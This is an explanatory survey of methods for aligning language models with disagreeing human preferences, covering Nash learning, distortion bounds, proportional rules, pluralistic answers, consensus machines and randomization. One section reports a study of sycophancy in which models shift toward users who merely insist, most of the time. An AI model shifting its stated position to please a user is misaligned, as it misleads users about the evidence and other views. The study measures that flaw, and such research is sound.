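Standard post-training gives each reply one score, and the scores rank replies by their Borda counts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that such scores cannot represent a cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues developed for language models in 2023, uses people's comparisons between replies directly. It treats training as a game in which two models each propose a reply and the model whose reply people prefer wins. A model has reached a Nash equilibrium when no other model's replies would be preferred to its own more than half the time on average.

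The model can learn by playing against itself. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the following procedure:

1. The current model writes several replies to the same prompt.
2. Each reply earns a reward equal to the average share of people who prefer it to the other replies in the group.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-earning replies more likely.
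4. After many rounds, the procedure returns an equal mixture of all the versions of the model.

Suppose a model's answers to the street question are initially 48% supportive, 10% neutral and 42% opposing. If two replies with the same stance count as a tie, a neutral reply wins 54.3% of its comparisons on average, a supportive one 51.1% and an opposing one 47.8%, so training makes neutral replies more common. Once most replies are neutral, neither of the other stances can become common again, because supportive replies win only 48% of their comparisons against neutral ones and opposing replies only 42%.

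In the market example, no reply is unbeatable. If the model mostly proposes the market, the garden starts to win, then the playground beats the garden, and the market beats the playground. Individual versions of the model may keep cycling among the three proposals, but their average can approach 60/10/30, which is why the last step mixes the versions.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is a maximal lottery if a tie counts as half a win for each reply, or if people who are indifferent choose at random. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when there are no tied votes, the equilibrium is one fixed reply if a Condorcet winner exists and a mix of replies otherwise. Developers usually add a KL penalty, so the result isn't exactly a maximal lottery.

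To test the theory, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of the base model Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 artificial comparisons for each population. In one population, three people in five ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the rest ranked red first, then green, then blue. Standard RLHF almost always returned red, which has the highest Borda count, while self-play almost always returned blue, the majority's favourite. In a population with a symmetric cycle, self-play returned each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF converged on green.

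The experiments confirm the theory in a very simple setting. The replies were single words, there was no KL penalty, and the self-play program had direct access to the preference shares in the data, while RLHF had to learn a reward model. The result for blue also shows that the method doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers, since the two people who preferred red had almost no influence on the replies. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a base model is closer to a random dictatorship in which people are weighted by how much text they have written.

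They also report that removing green from the first population left self-play's answer unchanged, while RLHF switched from red to blue. This stability doesn't hold in every case. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) describes three voters, two of whom prefer option A to option B, so a maximal lottery between the two never returns B. Adding an option C that creates a symmetric cycle raises B's probability to a third, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

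### How far average satisfaction can fall

Votes don't record strength of feeling, so a reply can win every pairwise vote and still satisfy people poorly. If partisans in the street poll rated the neutral reply only 0.01, it would still win, but its rating would average 0.109, compared with 0.53 for support.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this kind of loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They divide the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve by the average satisfaction a training method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. In the example, the ratio is 0.53/0.109, or about 4.9.

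They make one assumption that helps: each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so people choose less consistently between replies they rate almost equally. Someone who rates two replies u and v chooses the first with probability

1/(1 + exp(−k(u − v))),

where k measures how sharply people choose. (Gölz and colleagues write β for k, but it has nothing to do with the KL weight.) If k is 5, opponents choose almost at random between the neutral and supportive replies, and support beats neutral by 69% to 31%. A maximal lottery then returns support, which has the highest average rating. Inconsistent choices thus carry some information about how much people care.

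They don't carry enough to eliminate distortion. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

for every number of possible replies, even with unlimited data. To see why, let k be 5 and suppose 4.8% of people rate one special reply 1 and all others 0. Everyone else rates the special reply 0 and all others 0.02. A few strong preferences then balance many faint ones, and every pairwise vote is a tie. The special reply has an average rating of 0.048, about 2.5 times the 0.019 of the others, but the comparisons give no hint of which reply it is.

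Nash learning achieves exactly this limit. At equilibrium, its model wins at least half its comparisons against any rival, including the model with the highest average satisfaction. Let U be a model's average satisfaction and ℓ the average slope of the choice curve, which is [1/(1 + e^(−k)) − ½]/k. The curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is ¼, and Gölz and colleagues use the two slopes to show that

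0 ≤ win rate against the best model − ½ ≤ k × (¼ × U(Nash) − ℓ × U(best)).

Rearranging gives U(best)/U(Nash) ≤ 1/(4ℓ), which equals the limit above.

For standard RLHF without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most the square of this figure. The table gives both bounds.

| k | Chance of choosing a reply rated 1 over one rated 0 | Nash learning | Standard RLHF, at most |
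|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When people choose sharply, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about k, twice that of Nash learning. With a KL limit on how far the trained model may move from its reference model, Nash learning keeps the same bound, but the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with k. In the example that shows this, most comparisons involve a popular reply that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model scores that reply accurately but ranks two others in the wrong order, and the KL limit restricts the trained model to those two. The example relies on raters seeing a very different mix of replies from the one the reference model produces. Whether exponential distortion can occur when the mixes match is an open question.

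These figures are all for worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning satisfies people better on an ordinary question. In the original street poll, both methods favour the neutral reply.

The comparison so far has been with the best single model for everyone. If half the users want only reply A and half want only reply B, any single lottery satisfies people half the time on average, but a model that can tell the groups apart could satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a training method that meets the limit of Gölz and colleagues within every group on a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

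### Proportional answers from pairwise comparisons

High average satisfaction doesn't require a model to express minority views at all. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore make representation a requirement in itself. They consider four axioms, or conditions that a rule should satisfy:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a reply up in someone's ranking never makes it less likely.
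- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone ranks A above B, the model gives A at least as often as B.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** the model gives each reply at least α times as often as people rank it first, for some α above zero. If α is 1, the match is exact.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** by misreporting its preferences, a group can't push its favourite reply above a limit that depends on the group's size and reaches 100% only if the group is the whole population.

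| Rule | Monotonicity | Pareto efficiency | Proportional alignment | Bounded manipulability | Needs only pairwise shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (standard RLHF) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A method that always returns a Condorcet winner cannot satisfy proportional alignment. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, such a method never returns B, but proportional alignment with any α above zero requires B to appear sometimes.

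The Borda count fails bounded manipulability. Suppose 30% of people rank three replies A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Reply A has the highest Borda count. If the 45% pretend to rank A last, B overtakes it and the model gives B every time. Maximal lotteries also fail this axiom. Kim and colleagues show that in a nearly tied contest, a third of the population can make its favourite almost certain to be chosen.

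Random dictatorship satisfies all four axioms, but it can't be computed from pairwise shares. A second town could have 6 supporters, 52 neutral residents and 42 opponents. The supporters rank neutral second, the opponents rank it last because they dislike fence-sitting, and 47 of the neutral residents prefer support to opposition. Neutral then beats support by 52 to 48 and opposition by 58 to 42, and support beats opposition by 53 to 47. The original poll had the same results, so no method that uses only these results can distinguish a 48/10/42 split of first choices from a 6/52/42 split. A developer could avoid the problem by asking each person for a first choice instead of a comparison.

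Kim and colleagues' rule uses pairwise comparisons to set an upper limit on the share of people who rank each reply first. That share can't exceed the reply's vote share in its worst pairwise contest, because everyone who ranks it first votes for it in every contest. In the street poll, the limits are 48% for support, 52% for neutral and 42% for opposition. The rule divides each limit by their sum, 142%, and returns support 34% of the time, neutral 37% and opposition 30%. Support and opposition each get about 70% of their true share, but the neutral reply gets nearly four times its true share. With only two replies, the limits equal the true shares, so the rule matches them exactly.

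The rule also limits what the opponents could gain by lying. If they pretended to rank neutral last, opposition would rise from 30% to 40% of replies, but support would rise from 34% to 50%, so the lie would help supporters more.

The rule can be adjusted to favour majorities more strongly. Kim and colleagues tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF's recommendations won 78% of comparisons against films chosen at random, but its α was zero. The new rule's recommendations won 60% at its most proportional setting, with an α of 0.49.

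The gains in language models were less consistent. On questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers, a small model trained with the rule reached an α of only 0.09, compared with zero under DPO. Its win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% under DPO. Kim and colleagues also used ordinary prompts with two simulated groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population. When the groups differed in the style they preferred, α was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for DPO. When they differed in expertise, α was 0.14, compared with 0.13, so one group got its preferred kind of reply only about a seventh as often as its share of the population would require. A language model sorted these replies by group, which added errors to the measurement.

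## Answers that report the disagreement or seek common ground

If a model picks one view for each reply, by majority or by lottery, each user sees only one side of the argument. A reply can instead report the range of views or propose common ground, since people who disagree can sometimes endorse a statement that none of them started with. Showing several possibilities at once has a precedent in image restoration.

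### Several distinct restorations of one picture

Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023), in *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, found that several posterior samples, drawn to show a viewer the range of possible originals, mostly repeat the most likely solution. When a restoration model filled in the masked eyes of a face, none of ten random samples had glasses, although about 2 in 100 samples did.

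At that rate, someone who sees five samples has about a 10% chance of seeing any glasses, and it would take 114 samples to raise the chance to 90%. The problem is milder in the street poll, but five replies drawn in proportion from the 48/10/42 split would still include all three views only 34% of the time, mainly because the neutral view would often be missing.

Cohen and colleagues generated 100 restorations of each picture and looked for the best five to show. For faces, they used a network trained to recognise features such as smiles, hair colour and glasses, so that two restorations counted as far apart if their content differed. They compared three ways of choosing:

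- Sort the restorations into five clusters and show the one nearest the centre of each. Several clusters may still contain versions of the same common solution.
- Give rare kinds of restoration a higher chance of selection, so that the five cover the whole range evenly. This can leave out the most common solution.
- Start with a random restoration, then keep adding the one that is farthest from all those already chosen.

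For the street question, the farthest-point method might first pick a supportive reply at random, then an opposing one, then a neutral one, so three replies would cover all three views.

Online workers judged the farthest-point sets of restored faces the most diverse and the random samples the least. In another test, the researchers generated a 101st restoration and asked whether the five displayed included one very similar to it. The answer was yes about 60% of the time for both random samples and farthest-point sets, so the farthest-point sets added variety with little loss of coverage of the likely solutions. The method that favoured rare restorations did worse on this test when the task was to fill in missing regions.

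Generating 100 pictures to show five wastes computation, so Cohen and colleagues also modified diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. The modified model makes five pictures together and, at each step, makes each one less like the picture it most resembles, unless the two already differ enough. Users judged these sets more diverse than ordinary samples about 70% of the time when the task was to enlarge a picture and 60% when it was to fill in a gap. They preferred the image quality of the new sets 63% of the time for enlarging and 46% for filling gaps.

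The farthest-point method usually picks the strangest item in the pool early, because that item tends to be far from everything else. This is a weakness when the items are opinions. A view that 1% of people hold has a 63% chance of appearing in a pool of 100 random replies, and if it appears, it would probably be among the five chosen. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a smaller pool to keep out very improbable solutions. In a pool of 20, the view's chance of appearing is 18%.

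### A hedge, a list and a list with shares

A text can fit several views into one reply, as verbalized sampling does when it asks a model for several answers with probabilities. Here are three possible replies to the question of whether more car-free streets would be a good idea:

- A hedge: "Car-free streets have benefits and drawbacks, and a lot depends on local circumstances."
- A list: "Supporters want quieter streets that are safer to walk in. Opponents worry about deliveries and about access for people with limited mobility. Some residents have no preference."
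- A list with shares: "In a poll of 100 residents, 48 supported the policy, 42 opposed it and 10 were neutral. Supporters mostly wanted quieter, safer streets, while opponents worried about deliveries and access."

A reader can't tell from the hedge whether anyone disagrees. The list shows what the disagreement is about, but it would be the same in a town with 90 supporters, 5 opponents and 5 neutral residents. Only the last reply would let a reader tell the two towns apart.

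The theory of inverse problems explains why the shares help. Give each view its own slot, so that a supporter is (1, 0, 0), a neutral resident (0, 1, 0) and an opponent (0, 0, 1). The posterior mean for a randomly chosen resident is then (0.48, 0.10, 0.42), which is the poll result itself. If p stands for the true shares and q for the shares a reader infers from a reply, the expected squared error, added up over the slots, is

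1 − Σp² + Σ(q − p)².

| Reply | Shares the reader infers (support/neutral/oppose) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| List with shares | 48/10/42 | 0.58 |
| List, if the reader assumes equal shares | 33/33/33 | 0.67 |
| Most common view | 100/0/0 | 1.04 |
| Random view, in proportion | 100 for the view drawn | 1.17 |
| Hedge, if the reader takes it as a neutral verdict | 0/100/0 | 1.80 |

The list of views with their shares has the least error, and a random view has exactly twice as much, as the theory predicts. The list fails the realism test completely because no resident would answer a pollster that way, but a user who wants to know what people think doesn't need a reply that could pass as a resident's.

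### How many views a reply covers

Lake and colleagues counted "both" answers to yes-or-no questions, but many disputes have more than two sides. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test called OvertonBench that lets people define the sides themselves. It has 60 questions, 15 on US politics and 45 on subjects such as family, religion and work. The researchers recruited 1,208 people to represent the US population and gave each person three questions. For each question, the participants

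1. wrote a short statement of their own view
2. rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of eight models' replies represented that view
3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

A program then groups people who voted alike. The method comes from Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. It adapts k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into clusters, to handle the many statements each person hasn't seen, and it chooses the number of groups separately for each question. The groups seem to reflect real differences, because participants approved of 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

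A reply covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. The score is the fraction of groups covered, and a weighted version counts each group by its size. Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the example of a gun control question with six viewpoints. A reply that covered only the most common view, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed view, held by 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted score would be 0.66.

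Suppose each group in the street poll feels represented only if the reply states its view. A one-sided supportive reply would then score 0.33, or 0.48 weighted. The hedge would score at most 0.33, or 0.10 weighted, because only the neutral residents could feel represented. Both lists would score 1, because the test checks whether each view appears, not whether the reply says how common it is.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, and DeepSeek V3 did best. The average weighted score was higher, at 0.48, so the replies tended to cover the larger groups. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69.

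Some of the shortfall comes from how the test defines a viewpoint. Each question had only about 60 participants, and a group could consist of one person. On conversion therapy for gay people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reply satisfied groups that made up 82% of participants, yet it scored 0.15 because it covered only 2 of the 13 groups. The published figures imply that each of the other 11 groups had a single member. One person in 60 is far from the "significant swath" of the population that Sorensen and colleagues had in mind. The weighted score doesn't have this problem, but it is still far below 1. On gun control, seven of the eight replies satisfied no group.

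Covering more views may make a reply seem less neutral. For the seven models that another study had rated for political slant, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage on political questions. The model with the best coverage, o4-mini, also seemed the most slanted of the seven. A bland reply can avoid offending either party without representing anyone's views. But seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, and people may feel well represented by a reply that agrees with them.

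### Training a model to cover more views

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that one way to build a list of views without any training is to draw many samples from a model and combine them. This works poorly if the model gives nearly the same recommendation every time, so it may be necessary to prompt the model for different answers.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train the model to list the views unprompted. Their method, OP-GRPO, uses the same group-based reinforcement learning that Arabi and colleagues adapted for sampling. The model writes a list of perspectives followed by a summary, and a program compares the list with a reference list for that question. A reply can earn

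- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the fraction of reference perspectives that it matches
- up to 0.3 points for distinctness, the fraction of its own perspectives that aren't near-copies of each other
- up to 0.2 points for following the format.

Suppose the reference list for the street question has five perspectives, and a reply gives four, two of which are nearly the same. If the reply matches three of the five reference perspectives, its coverage is 3/5. Its distinctness is 3/4 because only three of its four perspectives are distinct.

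Each perspective in the reply can match only one reference perspective, and the two must be each other's closest match. Otherwise, a vague sentence about fairness could count as several perspectives at once. Fu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without this rule. On questions with five reference perspectives, its coverage was 55% with the rule and 39% without it.

The distinctness reward also prevents padding. Without it, replies kept getting longer during training, because each extra sentence was another chance of a match. Adding the reward made their length level off and left coverage about the same.

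After training, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B scored 47% for coverage when the prompt didn't ask for multiple views. When the prompt did ask for them, Qwen3-8B had scored 27% before training, and GPT-5.4 scored 39%. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, Qwen3-8B no longer led, scoring 0.43 to GPT-5.4's 0.44. The difference between the two tests may be due to the reference lists. A language model wrote the perspectives in the original lists and people reviewed them, so the training partly teaches Qwen3-8B to reproduce another model's account of what people believe.

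### False balance

None of the three rewards in OP-GRPO depends on how many people hold a view. A model trained this way could give a fringe opinion as much space as a common one, which is the false balance that Sorensen and colleagues warned about.

False balance does the most harm where opinion is lopsided. Under the error formula, if readers assume that every view on a list is equally common, the list adds Σ(q − p)² to the least possible error. The added error is only 0.08 in the street poll, because the two main sides are nearly equal, but it is 0.48 in the town with 90 supporters, 5 neutral residents and 5 opponents.

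Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the share of people who hold each view. This removes this error if the figures are right, but they add that models struggle to supply them. A poll can supply them for car-free streets, but most questions have no poll, and the model that Jang and colleagues tested misplaced 22% of the probability on average. If an estimate for the street poll moved 22 points from support to opposition, it would add 0.10 to the error, slightly more than giving no shares would. A model without reliable figures might do better to say only that opinion is closely divided or that few people hold a view.

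Another remedy is to set a minimum share that a group must reach to be included. A threshold of 5% would have removed all 11 one-person groups in the question on conversion therapy. But a fixed threshold would also remove small groups with a lot at stake, such as the few residents who can't reach their homes without a car, so a developer may want exceptions for people the decision affects directly.

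Neither remedy works for questions of fact, such as whether closing the streets would reduce accidents. For these, the model should state how strong the evidence is. It can also report the public's views, as long as it doesn't present them as evidence about accidents.

### Statements that both sides endorse

Some groups want a text they can agree on more than a map of their differences. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, tries to write one. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher known for his theory of how people reach understanding through discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) and the example system card in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describe the process:

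1. Participants write down their opinions on a question.
2. A language model drafts several candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts how strongly participants would endorse each one, and the system uses these predictions to search for a statement with broad support.
4. Participants criticise the statement, and the language model revises it in response.

The result isn't an average, because a consensus statement can add terms that the pollster's scale leaves out. Suppose residents would endorse two candidate statements in these numbers:

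| Statement | Supporters (48) | Neutral (10) | Opponents (42) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close more streets, but exempt deliveries and disabled drivers | 48 | 10 | 15 | 73 |
| Test more closures for six months, then hold a vote | 36 | 8 | 28 | 72 |

More than 70 residents would accept either one but still disagree about whether car-free streets are a good idea. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "common ground" this way, to mean what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. A statement can also identify the differences that the group recognises as legitimate, which makes a later vote or negotiation easier.

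*Habermolt* (2026) reports that people in a large UK study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements, and that these statements incorporated dissenting voices instead of simply siding with the majority.

Which of the two street statements wins depends on the goal the designers set. The exemptions win by one resident if the statements are ranked by total endorsement, but the trial wins easily if they are ranked by endorsement within the least satisfied group, because 67% of opponents support the trial and only 36% support the exemptions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a similar criticism by Palomo Hernández, who argues that a system's optimisation target, training data and method of aggregation all embody a view of what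 deliberation is for. Volpe objects to the aim of consensus itself. On his reading, Habermas never argued that discussion should be steered towards agreement. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also argue that such technical fixes take the politics out of public disputes and bypass the organisations that normally connect citizens with government.

Some systems report the disagreement. Habermolt describes Pol.is as a complement to the Habermas Machine because its votes and clusters show where people disagree. It also cites work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a slate of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A slate of ten for the street poll would contain about five supportive statements, four opposing ones and one neutral one.

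A chatbot can't easily copy the Habermas Machine when one person asks it a question. The machine's statements have standing because participants contributed opinions, read the drafts and criticised them. According to the system card, the machine also doesn't inform participants about the subject, so it relies on people who already know it. A model that wrote a consensus statement alone would be guessing what absent people would accept. It could still suggest a compromise, such as the six-month trial, as long as it didn't claim that the residents had agreed to it.

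### Agreement with whoever is asking

A model can also produce a false consensus by agreeing with each user in turn. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* calls this sycophantic consensus. A supporter of car-free streets hears that they are a good idea and an opponent hears the reverse, so neither learns that the other has reasonable objections. The paper proposes that a model should do three things when values conflict:

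- Scoping: say that a view is one of several reasonable ones.
- Signalling: name the opposing view or the contrary evidence.
- Repair: change position only for a reason, such as a new argument, and not because the user insists.

To test this, the researchers wrote 198 short conversations in which a user states an opinion and then, whatever the model replies, insists on a stronger version of it without offering a new argument. Three independent coders scored the second reply. Scoping (S) and signalling (G) count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Repair (R) counts as 1 if the model changes its position for a good reason or justifies keeping it, ½ in mixed cases and 0 if it gives in. The score is the average of

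S × G × R,

so a reply that lacks any of the three scores zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of conversations and had an average score of 0.21. Only 18% of its changes of position were for a good reason. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user 81% of the time and scored 0.14. Both models kept their position more often on claims that evidence could settle than on personal or professional matters.

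These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they were. The coders counted ambiguous changes of position as giving in, which would tend to overstate how often it happened, although the paper calls its figure a lower bound. In a third of the conversations, the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it wasn't always a mistake. Both models are also well behind current ones. But the test detects a fault that OvertonBench would miss, because a model can cover every view in its first reply and drop all but the user's in its second. Poll figures make this easier to notice, because if 42 of 100 residents oppose a policy, that number doesn't change when a supporter objects to it.

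### Developers' rules on contested questions

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. An earlier version, from February 2025, included the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists both as user-level rules, which users can override. The defaults therefore favour an even-handed account, but a user can ask for the case for one side, which is a form of steerable pluralism.

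*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press report on OpenAI's tests of political bias, lists three faults the company wants to prevent: speaking as if the model had political opinions of its own, amplifying a user's emotional political language and covering only one side of a contested topic. The article objects that OpenAI never defines bias. An answer that lists several views would avoid all three faults, but so might a hedge that tells the user nothing.

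OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, built around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. On contested questions, a list of views with reasons serves both values better than a verdict does. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August had also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions where treating all views equally would be false balance.

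In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what a person "really" wants or what a future society should choose. The model may raise facts and consequences that the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of the user's decision as the decision itself. This is also a reason for a model not to present its guess at a public consensus as the public's decision.

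Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz says it emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's own judgment of what would be a fair answer to a contested question.

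## Arguments for and against giving people different answers

A chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong answer can mislead millions of people, whereas a newspaper columnist's mistake misleads only that paper's readers. Switching to another chatbot may not help. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations from three companies to score 40 actions of the last four US administrations, twice a day for 30 days. Each score rated an action's long-term effect on the country from −5 to +5. When two different configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs only about 4% of the time. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with Obama's highest and Trump's second administration lowest.

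The chatbots may agree because the evidence supports their answer. But if that answer is wrong, or reflects values that many voters reject, nearly every user gets the same error or slant. Giving people different answers might prevent this. Much of the case for this comes from research on decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, and only part of it applies to advice.

### Decisions about people

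Suppose an employer's software rejects good applicants for an irrelevant reason, such as the college they attended. That is bad luck for them, but employers have no general duty to hire efficiently, and the applicants can try elsewhere. If every employer uses the same software, the main harm is that the same people are rejected everywhere. This harm would remain even if the software had a sensible reason, because a small gain for each employer isn't enough to justify shutting someone out of all work. One remedy is for each employer's software to choose at random among several models that perform about equally well, so an applicant whom one model rejects might get through with another.

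In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this pattern outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were unrelated. If three employers each reject half of all applicants, unrelated decisions would leave 12.5% with no interview. If all three used the same software and criteria, 50% would get no interview, so the ratio would be 4.

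Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared data has this effect by training groups of models on either the same people's records or separate samples. Sharing the records generally made the models fail the same individuals more often, although their error rates were nearly identical, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one.

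Uniformity can also hurt the people making the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when a group of decision-makers all use the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for randomization on grounds of fairness. They use the philosopher John Broome's idea that a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they get it. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one would have a 51% chance of survival with it while the other would have 49%. Always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, although their claims are almost equal. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim gives both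 patients a chance, which Broome regards as the next best thing to receiving the good.

Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objected that such a lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger. If two patients had survival chances of 99% and 1%, the second would still occasionally win. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery. For example, if 400 people applied for 100 places on a training programme, the 50 with the strongest claims would get places outright, and the next 100 would draw lots for the remaining 50 places.

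Jain and colleagues tested their partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records, with the aim of helping people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time, and the partial lottery reduced this by only 0.8%. They don't recommend lotteries everywhere. They argue that in criminal justice, a court has to judge each defendant on the facts of the case rather than in comparison with other defendants.

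### Which arguments apply to advice

Broome's argument is about goods that people can't share, but a reply can contain several views. In the street poll, the 48 supporters, 10 neutral residents and 42 opponents might all have a claim to be heard, and listing each view with its share satisfies all of those claims. Drawing one view at random always leaves out the other two. Lotteries are more relevant when a chatbot's advice determines who gets something scarce, for example if many employers ask the same model which candidates to interview.

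The worry about repeated errors does apply to advice. In the earlier example, there is a 70% chance that closing the streets would reduce accidents. If a million people ask whether it would, a model that always says yes misleads either nobody or all of them, and 300,000 on average. A model that says yes 70% of the time misleads either 300,000 or 700,000 people, and 420,000 on average. Random answers rule out the worst case but mislead more people on average. The model could avoid both problems by telling everyone that the chance is 70%.

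Sampling from a model's own answers doesn't remove a slant either, because a large sample will lean the same way as the model's probabilities. In Vasilyev's experiment, two runs of the same Claude configuration on the same day gave an action opposite signs less than 1% of the time, so users who asked again would nearly always have got the same verdict. A developer who wants real variety has to get it from other models or survey data.

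Different answers may be most useful for limiting a model's influence on public opinion. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The subjects first read advice on the dilemma. Among those who knew it came from ChatGPT, 70% approved of pushing the stranger after reading advice in favour, compared with 27% after advice against. Removing ChatGPT's reasons made no significant difference.

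If a chatbot had given the same advice to everyone, approval would have been 70% or 27%, depending on which answer it favoured. If it had given each answer to half the people at random, approval would have been between 48% and 49%. But an even mix of advice would probably still pull opinion towards an even split, because most people in earlier research opposed pushing the stranger.

The experiment took place in 2023, used answers from 2022 and tested only one dilemma, on which ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides. The effect may therefore be larger or smaller with current models or on questions such as the street policy.

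### What one draw hides from the user

The figures of 70% and 27% also support the main objection to random answers. They imply that at least 43 people in 100 would have judged a matter of life and death differently if they had read the opposite advice. Judgements look balanced overall only because the two kinds of advice influence people in opposite directions, and each person's judgement may still depend on which advice they happened to get.

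People may not notice when a chatbot's moral advice influences them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice affected users even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of the participants said the advice hadn't influenced their answers.

People who see a single answer also can't tell from it that others were possible. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people a single GPT-4 answer and two sets of ten answers, all to the same question. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust, which isn't surprising with so few people. In interviews, one participant said that a single answer was easier to trust, whereas a set of different ones suggested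 that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another trusted the model more after seeing the same response ten times, although a model can repeat a mistake just as consistently.

A proportional model would state a rare view as plainly as a common one. If 3% of people hold a view, about 30,000 of every million users would get it as the model's answer, and many might accept it. In a small study on factual questions, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people adopted ChatGPT's first answer in 9 of the 13 cases where it was wrong. Their average confidence in those cases was 6.15 out of 7.

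Contradictions can help users who notice them. In the same study, one participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, kept asking questions and reached the right answer. But in an experiment with a fictional assistant, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that inconsistent responses lowered people's average confidence from 5.24 to 4.68 without reliably affecting their accuracy.

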